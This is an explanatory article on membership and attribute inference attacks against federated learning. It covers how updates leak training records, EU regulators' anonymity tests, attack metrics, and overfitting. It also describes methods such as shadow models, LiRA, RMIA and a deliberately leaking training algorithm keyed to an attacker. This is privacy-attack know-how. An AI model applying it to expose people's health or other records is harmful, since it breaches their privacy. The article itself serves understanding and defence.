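# Membership and attribute inference in federated learning, and how overfitting leaks training data

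## What federated learning shares, and what the attacks try to find out

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not hand over. Each party, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change in the model to a central server, which combines the changes into one model for everyone. Developers have used the method to train speech recognition on phones without collecting the recordings. Health services have used it for brain tumours, where no single site held enough cases, according to *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing by Spain's data protection authority (the AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor.

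In federated learning, participants keep their records and share changes to the model. These changes are computed from the records and can carry information about them, as can the finished model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to infer an unknown sensitive value in a record whose other values they already have. How well either attack works depends partly on what the attacker can see, which is determined by how training proceeds.

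### One round of federated averaging

The model is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes in a record (for a patient, perhaps age, sex and a panel of blood values) and assigns each possible answer a probability, called a confidence score. The loss measures how wrong the model is on one record. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the confidence score for the correct answer, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.01 gives 4.6.

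In federated averaging (FedAvg), one of the two standard algorithms, the server starts each round by selecting some of the available clients and sending them the current global model. According to *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), the server usually selects hundreds to thousands of clients if they are phones or sensors, and five to ten if they are hospitals or data centres.

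Each selected client then trains the model on its own data. It takes a small batch of records and computes the gradient of the loss, a vector that gives, for each parameter, how the loss changes when that parameter changes. The client moves the parameters a short step against the gradient:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (sum of the gradients for the records in the batch)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The client repeats the step on each batch, often going through its data several times. The resulting local model typically fits the client's records better than the global model did.

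What the client sends back is its update: the parameters of the local model minus those of the global model it received. (Some systems send the local model itself, which amounts to the same thing, since the server has a copy of what it sent out.) The server averages the updates, typically giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of records:

new global model = old global model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ

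The Δs are the updates and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, and their updates to one parameter are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.05. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the parameter moves by 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.03, which is +0.02. The next round starts from the new value, and the rounds continue until the loss on a separate set of validation records settles. The generalisation gap is the model's average error on records from outside the training data, such as these, minus its average error on the training data. A model with a large gap has overfitted.

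Information about a record gets into an update through the sum in the local step's formula, which has one term for every record in the batch. If the batch holds a single record and the client takes a single step, the update is that record's gradient multiplied by a constant, so the server can test whether a particular record was used by computing its gradient and comparing it with the update. Larger batches and more steps make each record's contribution harder to isolate but don't remove it. In FedSGD, the other standard algorithm, each client takes one step on one batch and sends the gradient itself. Zhao and colleagues consider it a privacy advantage of FedAvg that the server sees only the beginning and end of local training.

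Published accounts disagree about what an update reveals, sometimes within one document. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) says in its background section that updates reflect no private or personal information about users. Yet the survey is largely about attacks and defences, and its introduction warns that membership inference becomes a greater risk when clients' data differ from one another. The AEPD takes a more guarded view, which agrees with the arithmetic above. It cautions against assuming that either the exchanged updates or the finished model are anonymous, but also judges that rebuilding training data from updates is complicated and succeeds only for a fraction of the data.

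### Who sees what

An attacker may be the server, one of the clients, or someone who only uses the finished model.

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | How the attacker can interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each selected client's update, round after round, and every global model | By sending clients an altered global model |
| Participating client | The successive global models it receives, and its own data and updates | By sending back a crafted update |
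| Outside user | The finished model's answers, with or without confidence scores | Only by choosing what to ask |

The server has access to the most information, because it can link each update to the client that sent it and track that client over time. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, removes much of this access. Anyone who intercepts unencrypted traffic gets the same updates as the server. In systems without a server, clients send parameters directly to each other, so each client can learn about its neighbours roughly what a server could.

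A participating client sees less than the server, but it can still learn about other clients' updates. It can subtract one global model from the next to get the weighted average of everyone's updates for that round. If it knows its own weight, it can also subtract its own contribution, leaving only the other clients' contributions. In a federation of a thousand phones, the remainder mixes many people's data, but if there are only two hospitals, it is the other hospital's update multiplied by a known factor.

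Most research on ordinary, centralised training assumes that the attacker is an outside user. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, stress that federated learning is very different, because the likely attackers are insiders who can work during training and collect many historical versions of the model. An outsider has only the last version. If the developer publishes its parameters, the outsider gains what researchers call white-box access, rather than black-box access to answers only, but still can't see the earlier versions or the separate updates.

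A passive attacker follows the protocol and analyses the information it receives. An active attacker interferes with the process, for instance by returning parameters chosen to make the model react more strongly to a record of interest. In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), published on a UK government blog, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advises developers to assess the risk of an attacker manipulating the model or observing gradients, changes in the model over time or a single client's update. Passive attacks are harder to police because they leave nothing in the training process for other parties to notice.

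### Membership, attributes and whole records

Suppose several hospitals jointly train a model to predict whether a cancer drug will work, using each patient's age, sex, routine blood values and one genetic marker. Everyone in the training data has cancer. An insurer has these same values for a customer, Maria, from tests unrelated to cancer, but has no record of a diagnosis. Using the model to work out whether Maria's record was in the training data is membership inference. If the insurer instead has everything except the genetic marker and uses the model to infer it, that is attribute inference. Reconstruction is a more ambitious attack that aims to recover whole records the attacker did not already have.

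Membership inference can harm Maria even though the attacker must already have her record. Everyone in the training data has had cancer, which her record does not show, so an attacker who learns that her record was in the data learns that she has had cancer.

How much an attacker learns from a person's membership in the training data depends on who else is in it. Bai and colleagues observe that an attacker who finds a person's record in the training data of a cancer prediction model may infer that the person has cancer. But developers normally train such models on healthy people as well. If half of the records come from people without cancer, the attacker can infer from membership alone only a 50% chance that the person has it, though this may still be far more than the attacker knew before. If a model of treatment response is trained only on patients, the attacker can infer that anyone in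 the data has the disease. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a person's membership in the training data of a model built from a whole country's tax records.

An attacker who has established that a record was in the training data can also concentrate further attacks on it. Membership inference can help defenders too. Bai and colleagues note that a person who has asked a company to delete their data could use the technique to check whether the data still influences the model.

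### How European regulators treat the risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data, so it matters whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority put that question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body responsible for consistent application of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, concluded that such models are not always anonymous and that national authorities have to decide case by case.

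A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB says membership inference may be possible "in realistic scenarios" and lists it, along with attribute inference, among the attacks against which a developer might test. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the tested attack. Authorities may also ask whether the developer used regularisation to reduce overfitting and, "crucially", whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of training. They may expect less testing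 of a model that only employees can reach than of one open to the public.

A more detailed test followed on 7 July 2026 in the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which treat data as anonymous if they meet three criteria. The third, "No Inference", is most relevant to the attacks described here. Data meet it if nobody can draw an inference from them that is both specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. The guidelines explicitly apply this criterion to AI models. They also discuss membership inference under its own heading, using the example of a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club from which an analyst can work out that someone named Alex is a member.

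When the reasoning behind an inference is opaque, the EDPB suggests testing whether it depends on a person's data by producing the data or model twice, once with the person's records and once without. If the inference works equally well both times, it rests on facts about the population at large. In one example, a bank learns from anonymised past loans which kinds of borrower fail to repay, then judges a new applicant who was never in the dataset to be a poor risk. The applicant may well suffer for it, but the dataset has not leaked anything about them.

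This comparison is especially important for attribute inference. If most patients with blood values like Maria's carry the genetic marker, an attacker could use the model to guess whether she carries it just as accurately if her record had never been in the training data. The guess may be right, and Maria may have good reason to object to it, but it doesn't leak her record. A correct finding of membership is different because it depends on her record being in the training data.

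Failing a criterion leads to a further analysis of whether someone could actually identify a person, and the answer can differ from one party to another. By this reasoning, a hospital's update could be personal data for a server able to run an inference attack on it, while the finished model is anonymous for an outside user who sees only its top answer.

The guidelines are still a draft, with a public consultation that runs until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The underlying law is also under revision, although its central definition may well survive. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported on 22 October 2026 that the Council of the EU had agreed to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, and that negotiations with the European Parliament would follow.

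Neither document sets a numerical threshold for a successful attack. Under the draft guidelines, an attack can count as effective even if it succeeds against only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker must be confident enough to treat that person differently. In the EDPB's example, someone who infers the salaries of all the employees of a large organisation and gets one right does not violate the criterion, because they cannot tell which one is right.

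### Measuring whether an attack works

Research results can be hard to interpret because, as in the salary example, an attack can be right quite often without giving the attacker usable confidence about any one person.

Most membership attacks score each record, and the attacker flags every record that scores above some threshold as a member. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

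Accuracy is the share of all records that the attack correctly classifies as members or non-members. It depends heavily on the proportion of members. If 1,000 of a million people are members, an attack that labels everyone a non-member is 99.9% accurate but identifies no members. Researchers therefore often test on equal numbers of members and non-members, so that random guessing is 50% accurate. Advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, whatever the proportion of members.

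The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that wrongly flag half the non-members, it can hide an attack that identifies a few people with near certainty but is useless on the rest. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, is meant to detect such an attack by measuring the share of members an attacker can find while almost never mistaking a non-member for a member.

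An attack that catches 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% has an advantage of 0.009. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is 50.45%, barely better than guessing. But among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags ten members and one non-member, so about 91% of its flags are correct. An attack that catches 50.9% of members at a false positive rate of 50% has the same advantage and accuracy, but only about 50.4% of its flags are correct.

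The 91% figure comes from a test in which half of the candidates are members, a proportion real attackers seldom have. Suppose the 1,000 members are hidden among a million people. The first attack still flags ten of them, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 999,000, which is 999 people. Only ten of the 1,009 flags, or about 1%, are correct. A flag still multiplies the odds of membership by ten (1% divided by 0.1%), but those odds now start at about 1 in 1,000. For half of its flags to be correct while it catches the same 1% of members, the attack would need a false positive rate of about 0.001%.

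Outside knowledge can help an attacker as much as a better attack would. If the attacker has learned which 10,000 people attended the participating clinics, and all 1,000 members are among them, the same attack flags ten members and nine non-members, so a flag is right more than half the time. An insurer with access to billing records could plausibly narrow the list of candidates this way.

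## Why overfitted models reveal their training records

An overfitted model has a lower loss on its training records than on new ones, so an attacker who can measure the loss on a record has evidence about whether it was in the training data. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) quantifies how strong this evidence is. The analysis covers centralised training, but it applies equally to the local and global models in federated learning.

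### The membership experiment

Yeom and colleagues define membership inference as a game:

1. A trainer draws n records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer flips a fair coin. On heads, the trainer picks one of the n training records at random. On tails, the trainer draws a fresh record from the population.
3. The attacker receives the record, the model, the number n and a description of the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

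In this game, the attacker's advantage equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus 1.

On tails, the record comes from the whole population, including people who happen to be in the training data. Any given record is therefore equally likely to turn up on heads and on tails, and the attacker can learn nothing from the record alone. All of the advantage has to come from the model. (Occasionally the fresh record is also a training record, but in a large population this is too rare to matter.)

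### An attack that uses only the loss

Suppose the loss on a record always lies between 0 and B. The attacker computes the model's loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss ÷ B and "member" otherwise, so a lower loss makes the answer "member" more likely.

Averaged over many records, the attacker answers "non-member" at these rates:

for non-members: average loss on new data ÷ B

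for members: average loss on training data ÷ B

The advantage is the difference between the two rates:

advantage = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) ÷ B = generalisation gap ÷ B

For a classifier, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then B is 1, and the advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 100% of its training records and 80% of new records correctly. The attacker answers "member" whenever the model is right, and so gives that answer for every member and 80% of non-members, for an advantage of 0.2. If half the records tested are members, the attacker is right about all the members and 20% of the non-members, or 60% of the records overall.

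The attack needs only the model's top answer, not its confidence scores. A wrong answer from this model proves that the record was not in the training data, but a right answer is only weak evidence that it was. On the balanced test, only 100 of every 180 "member" verdicts (56%) are correct.

The theorem concerns a training procedure, because Yeom and colleagues average the gap over all the training sets that the trainer might have drawn. It also requires the loss to have an upper limit, so the formula doesn't directly apply to the negative logarithm of the confidence score, which has none.

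### When the model predicts a number

Some models predict a number, such as a drug dose. Yeom and colleagues analyse the case where the model's errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ_S on training records and a larger one, σ_D, on new records. The attacker's best strategy is to answer "member" when the error is small enough to be more likely under the training distribution. If r = σ_D ÷ σ_S, the advantage is

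erf(r × √(ln r ÷ (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r ÷ (r² − 1)))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and erf(x ÷ √2) is the probability that a normally distributed value falls within x standard deviations of its mean. The advantage is 0 when r is 1 and approaches 1 as r grows.

When errors on new data have twice the standard deviation of training errors (σ_S), the cut-off is 1.36σ_S. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have errors below it, which gives an advantage of about 0.32.

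Developers often publish only one standard error, so the attacker may not know r. Yeom and colleagues suggest using σ_S as the cut-off. When r is 2, this lowers the advantage only to about 0.30. On real data, including the records of 4,819 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, attackers without σ_D did much better than the formula predicts. The training errors clustered more tightly around zero than they would under a normal distribution, which made members easier to pick out.

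### A test that takes one query

Yeom and colleagues also tried a threshold attack on image classifiers. The attacker queries the model once with a record, computes the loss from the confidence scores, and classifies the record as a member if its loss is below the average training loss, which developers often report. The tests used equal numbers of members and non-members from MNIST (handwritten digits) and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes).

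The attack flagged more than 99% of members on all three datasets. Its precision, the share of flagged records that were members, was 0.505 on MNIST, 0.694 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100. An earlier attack that required training hundreds of shadow models had precisions of 0.517, 0.72 to 0.74, and above 0.99 on the same datasets, respectively.

Since the attack flags nearly every member, its precision depends on how many non-members it also flags. The precision figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 98% of non-members on MNIST, 44% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. A model that generalises well to new digits has a low loss on nearly all of them, so the threshold cannot separate them from training digits. If a model fits its training photographs closely but often misclassifies new ones, its loss is high on many non-members, and the attack correctly rejects them.

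These rates correspond to advantages of about 0.02, 0.56 and 0.86. In a related experiment with the same family of networks, the gap between training and test accuracy was below 0.02 for the larger MNIST networks and reached 0.52 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on CIFAR-100. The advantage therefore tracks the accuracy gap closely.

With only one member among every thousand candidates, though, more than 99% of the flags would be wrong even on CIFAR-100.

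### Sufficient but not necessary

The bounded-loss theorem proves that overfitting is sufficient for leakage. If a training procedure has a positive generalisation gap, an attacker with one query can achieve an advantage of at least the gap divided by the maximum loss. The theorem sets a floor, and other attacks may do better. It sets no ceiling, so a small gap doesn't show that a model is safe. (The same paper derives a ceiling from differential privacy, and a related theorem for attribute inference.)

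To prove that a model can leak membership without overfitting, Yeom and colleagues constructed a training algorithm designed to leak. The algorithm and the attacker share a few secret keys. For each training record and each key, the algorithm computes a random-looking input and a random-looking label, and adds the pair to the training data. To test a record, the attacker computes the same pairs, submits the inputs to the model and compares its outputs with the labels. If they all match, the attacker concludes that the record was a member. For a non-member, they all match only by chance, about once in 1,000 tries with ten classes and three keys.

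The extra inputs look like noise and almost never match a real record, so the model's behaviour on real data and the gap hardly change. The formal proof replaces the extra training with a lookup table inside the model. It shows that a trainer can modify any training procedure with a small gap so that the resulting model reveals membership almost perfectly, while the gap stays nearly as small. The proof assumes that the loss has a maximum and that a record's input values determine its label.

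The version with extra training data also worked in practice. With three keys, it reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points, and in large enough networks the attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on all three image datasets. The MNIST result is the most striking because those networks had almost no generalisation gap.

This attack requires a dishonest supplier of training software, such as a third-party library or a cloud service. In a federation, the organiser could be that supplier if it writes the program that clients run. The attack does not show that honest training leaks data without overfitting, though there is separate evidence that it can.

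### How well the gap predicts leakage

Later theory supports the link under particular assumptions. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, showed that average leakage is proportional to the gap between training and test loss if one loss threshold suits every record. He tested this assumption by giving each record its own threshold, and the attack's accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Because accuracy is an average, this test could miss a few records for which an individual threshold helps a lot. Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida (2023), in *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proved that attacks on overfitting procedures can succeed with high probability in one class of non-linear regression problems.

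A correlation between the accuracy gap and attack success doesn't show how much of the leakage the gap causes. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022), Baluta, Shen and colleagues trained networks of different designs and sizes on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with shadow models. Overall, networks with larger gaps were easier to attack. But the networks fell into two clusters according to their design, and within each cluster, those with larger gaps were harder to attack.

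Network size can affect both the accuracy gap and the attack, so it could explain part of the overall pattern. In the raw data, attack accuracy was 0.47 higher at an accuracy gap of 0.914 than at a gap of 0.007. When Baluta and colleagues compared networks with the same number of parameters, the estimated effect fell to 0.3, so the gap accounts for about two-thirds of the raw difference.

### Why a client's local model overfits

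A client trains on a small part of the federation's data, and that part may be unlike the rest. The client may also go through the same records many times. Each of these tends to widen the gap.

The fewer records a client has, the more each one influences the local model. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple classifier that stores the average of each class's training records. With S records in a class, adding one shifts the average by an amount proportional to 1 ÷ S. This shift is hidden by random variation in which other records are in the class, which changes the average by an amount proportional to 1 ÷ √S. The ratio of the shift to this variation therefore falls as 1 ÷ √S, and so does the attacker's advantage at a fixed false positive rate.

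Tobaben and colleagues found roughly the same relationship when they retrained the last layer of large image networks centrally, without clients, and attacked them using 256 reference models. A hundred times as many records per class would cut the typical advantage by a factor of ten, but would cut the advantage for the most exposed record by a factor of only about 3.5. They expect models trained from scratch to be more vulnerable.

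Early in training, a model mostly learns patterns that many records share. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) attributes the greater leakage later in training to the model starting to fit outliers. A client that makes ten passes over its data before sending an update therefore has more opportunity to fit individual records than one that makes a single pass.

*Source Inference Attacks* (2023) measured how local passes and skewed labels affect the attack's success rate with ten clients. The server knows that a record belongs to one of the clients and guesses which one by choosing the local model with the lowest loss on that record. Random guessing is right 10% of the time. The table gives the success rate in the best of 20 rounds.

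| Dataset | Labels across clients | 1 local pass | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nearly even | 16.6% | 47.8% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Strongly skewed | 56.8% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| MNIST | Nearly even | 12.1% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| MNIST | Strongly skewed | 58.4% | 53.1% | 42.3% |

Extra training passes helped the attacker greatly on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed labels, where they also widened the generalisation gap. On MNIST with evenly distributed labels they made little difference, and with skewed labels they hurt the attack. The paper suggests this was because the extra training also improved the local models on other clients' digits, which made the clients harder to tell apart.

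**Skewed labels.** When one client holds mostly deer photographs and another mostly trucks, each local model fits its own classes and does badly on the rest. The table shows how much this helps the server, but not all of the increase is leakage about individual records. A model trained almost entirely on deer will also have a low loss on deer photographs outside its training data. The server can therefore assign a deer photograph to the right client even if that photograph had no detectable effect on the model. A gap measured against the whole federation's test data also combines memorisation of records with specialisation in a class. A researcher would have to compare the model's performance on the client's deer photographs with its performance on new ones to separate the two effects.

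**Clients usually train on the same records in every round.** In *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ten clients with evenly distributed data each made one local pass per round. The gap in loss between members and non-members widened markedly after about 60 rounds, when each client had gone through its data about 60 times. *CSVAR* (2025) likewise reports an attack AUC close to 0.5 for moderately trained models and 0.70 for heavily overfitted ones.

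Experiments can exaggerate this effect by training for longer than a real operator would. *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning* (2021) notes that the client's model was overfitting in an influential earlier test set-up, which ran for up to 300 rounds on CIFAR-100, and that the server might have stopped sooner. High attack accuracies from that set-up are therefore a poor guide to the risk in a federation that stops training when its validation loss settles.

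### What averaging does to local overfitting

Averaging counteracts overfitting because clients' updates are more alike in how they fit general patterns than in how they fit the details of individual records. Suppose a client has a weight of 0.1. If every client makes the same change to a parameter, the global model changes by the full amount, but a change that only this client makes shrinks to a tenth of its size. The client starts the next round from the global model, so its local model also loses most of what it had fitted to its own records alone.

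In *Poison to Detect*, El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025) measured the effect on a client of losing this protection. In their experiment, a dishonest server left the other clients' updates out of the model it returned to the target client. They ran Yeom and colleagues' threshold attack on the target's model with and without honest averaging.

| Dataset | AUC, honest averaging | AUC, others left out | Gap, honest averaging | Gap, others left out |
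|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.511 | 0.701 | 0.048 | 0.856 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.504 | 0.655 | 0.161 | 0.740 |
| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 0.751 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 2.619 |

On MNIST and EuroSAT, honest averaging kept this simple attack close to random guessing. On PathMNIST, it left a large gap and an AUC of 0.751, so a client cannot rely on averaging alone for protection. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) studied brain-scan models shared by eight participants and found that federated training reduced overfitting compared with centralised training but didn't prevent attacks by other participants. Average attack accuracy was roughly 60% with evenly distributed data and 64% with skewed data, and some attackers reached 80% against particular participants.

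Averaging can also come too late to undo earlier overfitting. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks*, studied systems of up to 150 participants who average models with their neighbours instead of using a server. Mixing models more widely reduced leakage. When each participant had only two neighbours, changing the neighbours over time lowered attack accuracy from 72.0–98.8% to 67.0–94.6% across four datasets. (These are upper limits for this type of attack, because the researchers used the true membership labels to choose the best threshold.)

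Models with the same generalisation gap could leak very different amounts. Once a model had overfitted, narrowing the gap in later rounds did not remove the leakage. Touat and colleagues suggest that the peak gap, which usually occurs early in training, determines how much a model leaks later. A developer who measures the gap only at the end could therefore underestimate the risk.

Averaging also doesn't protect a client from a server that can read its update, because the update reflects a local model that has just finished fitting the client's records. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (2022) found that the updates participants exchange in a serverless system contain information specific to each one's data, even when the system generalises perfectly. An attacker who can read individual updates therefore doesn't need the shared model to be overfitted.

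## Inferring membership from confidence scores

The loss-threshold attack is a weak test because it applies the same cut-off to every record. A clear photograph of a ship gets a high confidence score whether or not the model trained on it, so a low loss is little evidence of membership. An unusual photograph of a ship may get only a moderate score from a model that trained on it, but a far lower one from a model that did not.

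In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the loss-threshold attack on a classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, with another 25,000 held out as non-members. They used standard techniques to limit overfitting. The attack was right 60% of the time, but it could confidently identify only non-members. The 1% of photographs with the highest losses were all non-members, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest losses, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, were in the training set.

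A better test compares the target model's score for a record with the scores from similar models, some trained on that record and some not. The attacker cannot retrain the target model, but can train these reference models instead.

### Training models to imitate the target

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced this technique under the name of shadow training. It has four steps:

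1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data and trains several reference models on different samples of them.
2. The attacker queries each reference model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and labels the resulting confidence scores "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a classifier on these labelled scores, with a separate version for each class of record.
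4. The attacker queries the target with the record of interest and runs the classifier on the scores that come back.

The main tests attacked models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on 10,000 shopping histories to sort customers into 100 purchasing styles. The researchers did not know what kind of model either service built, so they trained their 20 reference models with the same service as the model under attack. In a test on the Google model with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack found more than 99% of the members, and 93.5% of the records it flagged were members.

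An attacker could still infer membership without any real shopping histories. In one variant, the attacker started from random records and kept any change that raised the target's confidence. Producing each artificial record this way took 156 queries on average. With reference models trained on these records, the attack had a precision of 89.6% but found only 53% of members. Against a Google model that predicted the main procedure of Texas hospital patients, precision was above 70% for half of the 100 procedures.

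The shopping models also provided early evidence that the accuracy gap is an incomplete guide to leakage.

| Service and setting | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap | Median attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.999 | 0.656 | 0.343 | 0.94 |
| Amazon, up to 10 passes over the data | 0.941 | 0.468 | 0.473 | 0.74 |
| Amazon, up to 100 passes | 1.000 | 0.504 | 0.496 | 0.84 |

The Amazon model with the larger gap between training and test accuracy leaked more than the other Amazon model, but the Google model leaked the most despite having the smallest gap. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a more overfitted model leaks more only when the models compared are of the same type, and that a model's type and structure also affect leakage. Amazon and Google did not disclose their training methods, so the experiment could not show which feature of Google's model caused the greater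 leakage.

The attack also seemed to work better on models with more classes. Its precision rose from 50.5% when the Google model sorted shoppers into two styles to 93.5% when it sorted them into 100. The researchers suggest that a model with more classes has to store more information about its training data. But the gap between training and test accuracy also grew, from 0.015 to 0.340, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of overfitting.

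### The Likelihood Ratio Attack

Shokri and colleagues' classifier treats all records of a class alike, so it still confuses an easy non-member with a member. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, calibrates the test to each record. The attacker trains a large number of reference models, typically 256, on random halves of a pool that includes the record, so that half of the models train on it and half do not. The attacker then takes each model's confidence p in the record's correct answer and rescales it:

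φ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Raw confidence scores bunch up near 0 and 1, but the rescaled scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the scores from models trained without it. The last step is to compute φ for the target model and compare how likely that value is under each distribution:

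ratio = probability density of φ with the record ÷ probability density of φ without it

Suppose that for Maria's record the scores average 4 in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target's score is 3.8, a confidence of 0.978. The ratio is

exp(((3.8 − 2)² − (3.8 − 4)²) ÷ 2) = exp(1.6) ≈ 5

The target's score is therefore about five times as likely if Maria's record was in the training data. The same confidence can mean something quite different for another record, as these invented cases show (the standard deviation is 1 throughout):

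| Record | Mean φ with the record | Mean φ without it | Target's confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's | 4 | 2 | 0.978 (φ = 3.8) | 5 |
| A very typical patient's | 4 | 3.9 | 0.978 (φ = 3.8) | 0.99 |
| A very unusual patient's | 1 | −3 | 0.731 (φ = 1) | about 3,000 |

The unusual patient's record has the lowest confidence and provides by far the strongest evidence of membership. A loss threshold would rank it last.

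When members are rare, a ratio of 5 is still weak evidence, so an attacker who wants few false positives has to set the threshold far higher.

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and earlier attacks on the same models:

| Attack | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
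| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| A loss threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

A 2019 approach gave each record its own loss threshold, which lowered average accuracy but made confident identification possible. On CIFAR-10, rescaling the scores and fitting normal distributions to them then raised the true positive rate from 1.7% to 5.6%. Querying the target model with flipped and shifted copies of each photograph raised it to 8.4%.

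At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA identified 2.2% of CIFAR-10 members, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 2,200. If one candidate in 1,000 were a member, about 69% of flags would be correct. That estimate is fragile because the test had 25,000 non-members. A rate of 0.001% therefore allows 0.25 false positives, which in practice means none, so each result depends on the single highest-scoring non-member.

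LiRA also showed that one CIFAR-10 model was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same accuracy gap. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss is a better indicator. This ratio is strongly related to LiRA's success, and a developer can compute it without running an attack. Models with the same accuracy gap can have different loss ratios because loss, unlike accuracy, depends on how confident a model is in its correct answers.

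LiRA's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The attack weakens quickly with fewer than 64 reference models, and half of them must train on the record of interest, so the attacker has to train new models for each new batch of candidates. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only models trained without the record. It measures how unlikely the target model's confidence would be for a non-member. In Maria's case, a model that had not trained on her record would score 3.8 or higher about 3.6% of the time. In Carlini and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version identified 7.1% of members, close to the full attack's 8.4%.

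### Managing with one or two reference models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the original code and found the offline version much weaker than Carlini and colleagues had reported. Their method, the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA), needs far fewer reference models because it takes only an average from them. It judges whether a record's score is unusual by comparing the record with others from the same population.

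For each record, the attacker computes how much more confident the target is than the reference models:

gain = target's confidence ÷ average confidence of the reference models

Suppose the target's confidence in the correct answer for Maria's record is 0.9 and the reference models' average is 0.6. Her gain is the ratio of the two, 1.5. An easy record might have confidences of 0.99 and 0.98, for a gain of only 1.01. The attacker also computes the gain for many records that were not in the training data. Maria's score is the share of these records whose gain is lower than hers, so if she exceeds 995 out of 1,000, her score is 0.995. A stricter version counts only the records whose gain hers exceeds by some factor. Flagging every record that scores at least 0.99 should produce a false positive rate of about 1%.

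Strictly, half of the models used to compute each average should have been trained on the record. To avoid training new models for every candidate record, the attacker can use only models that were not trained on it and scale their average up, because training on a record usually raises a model's confidence on it.

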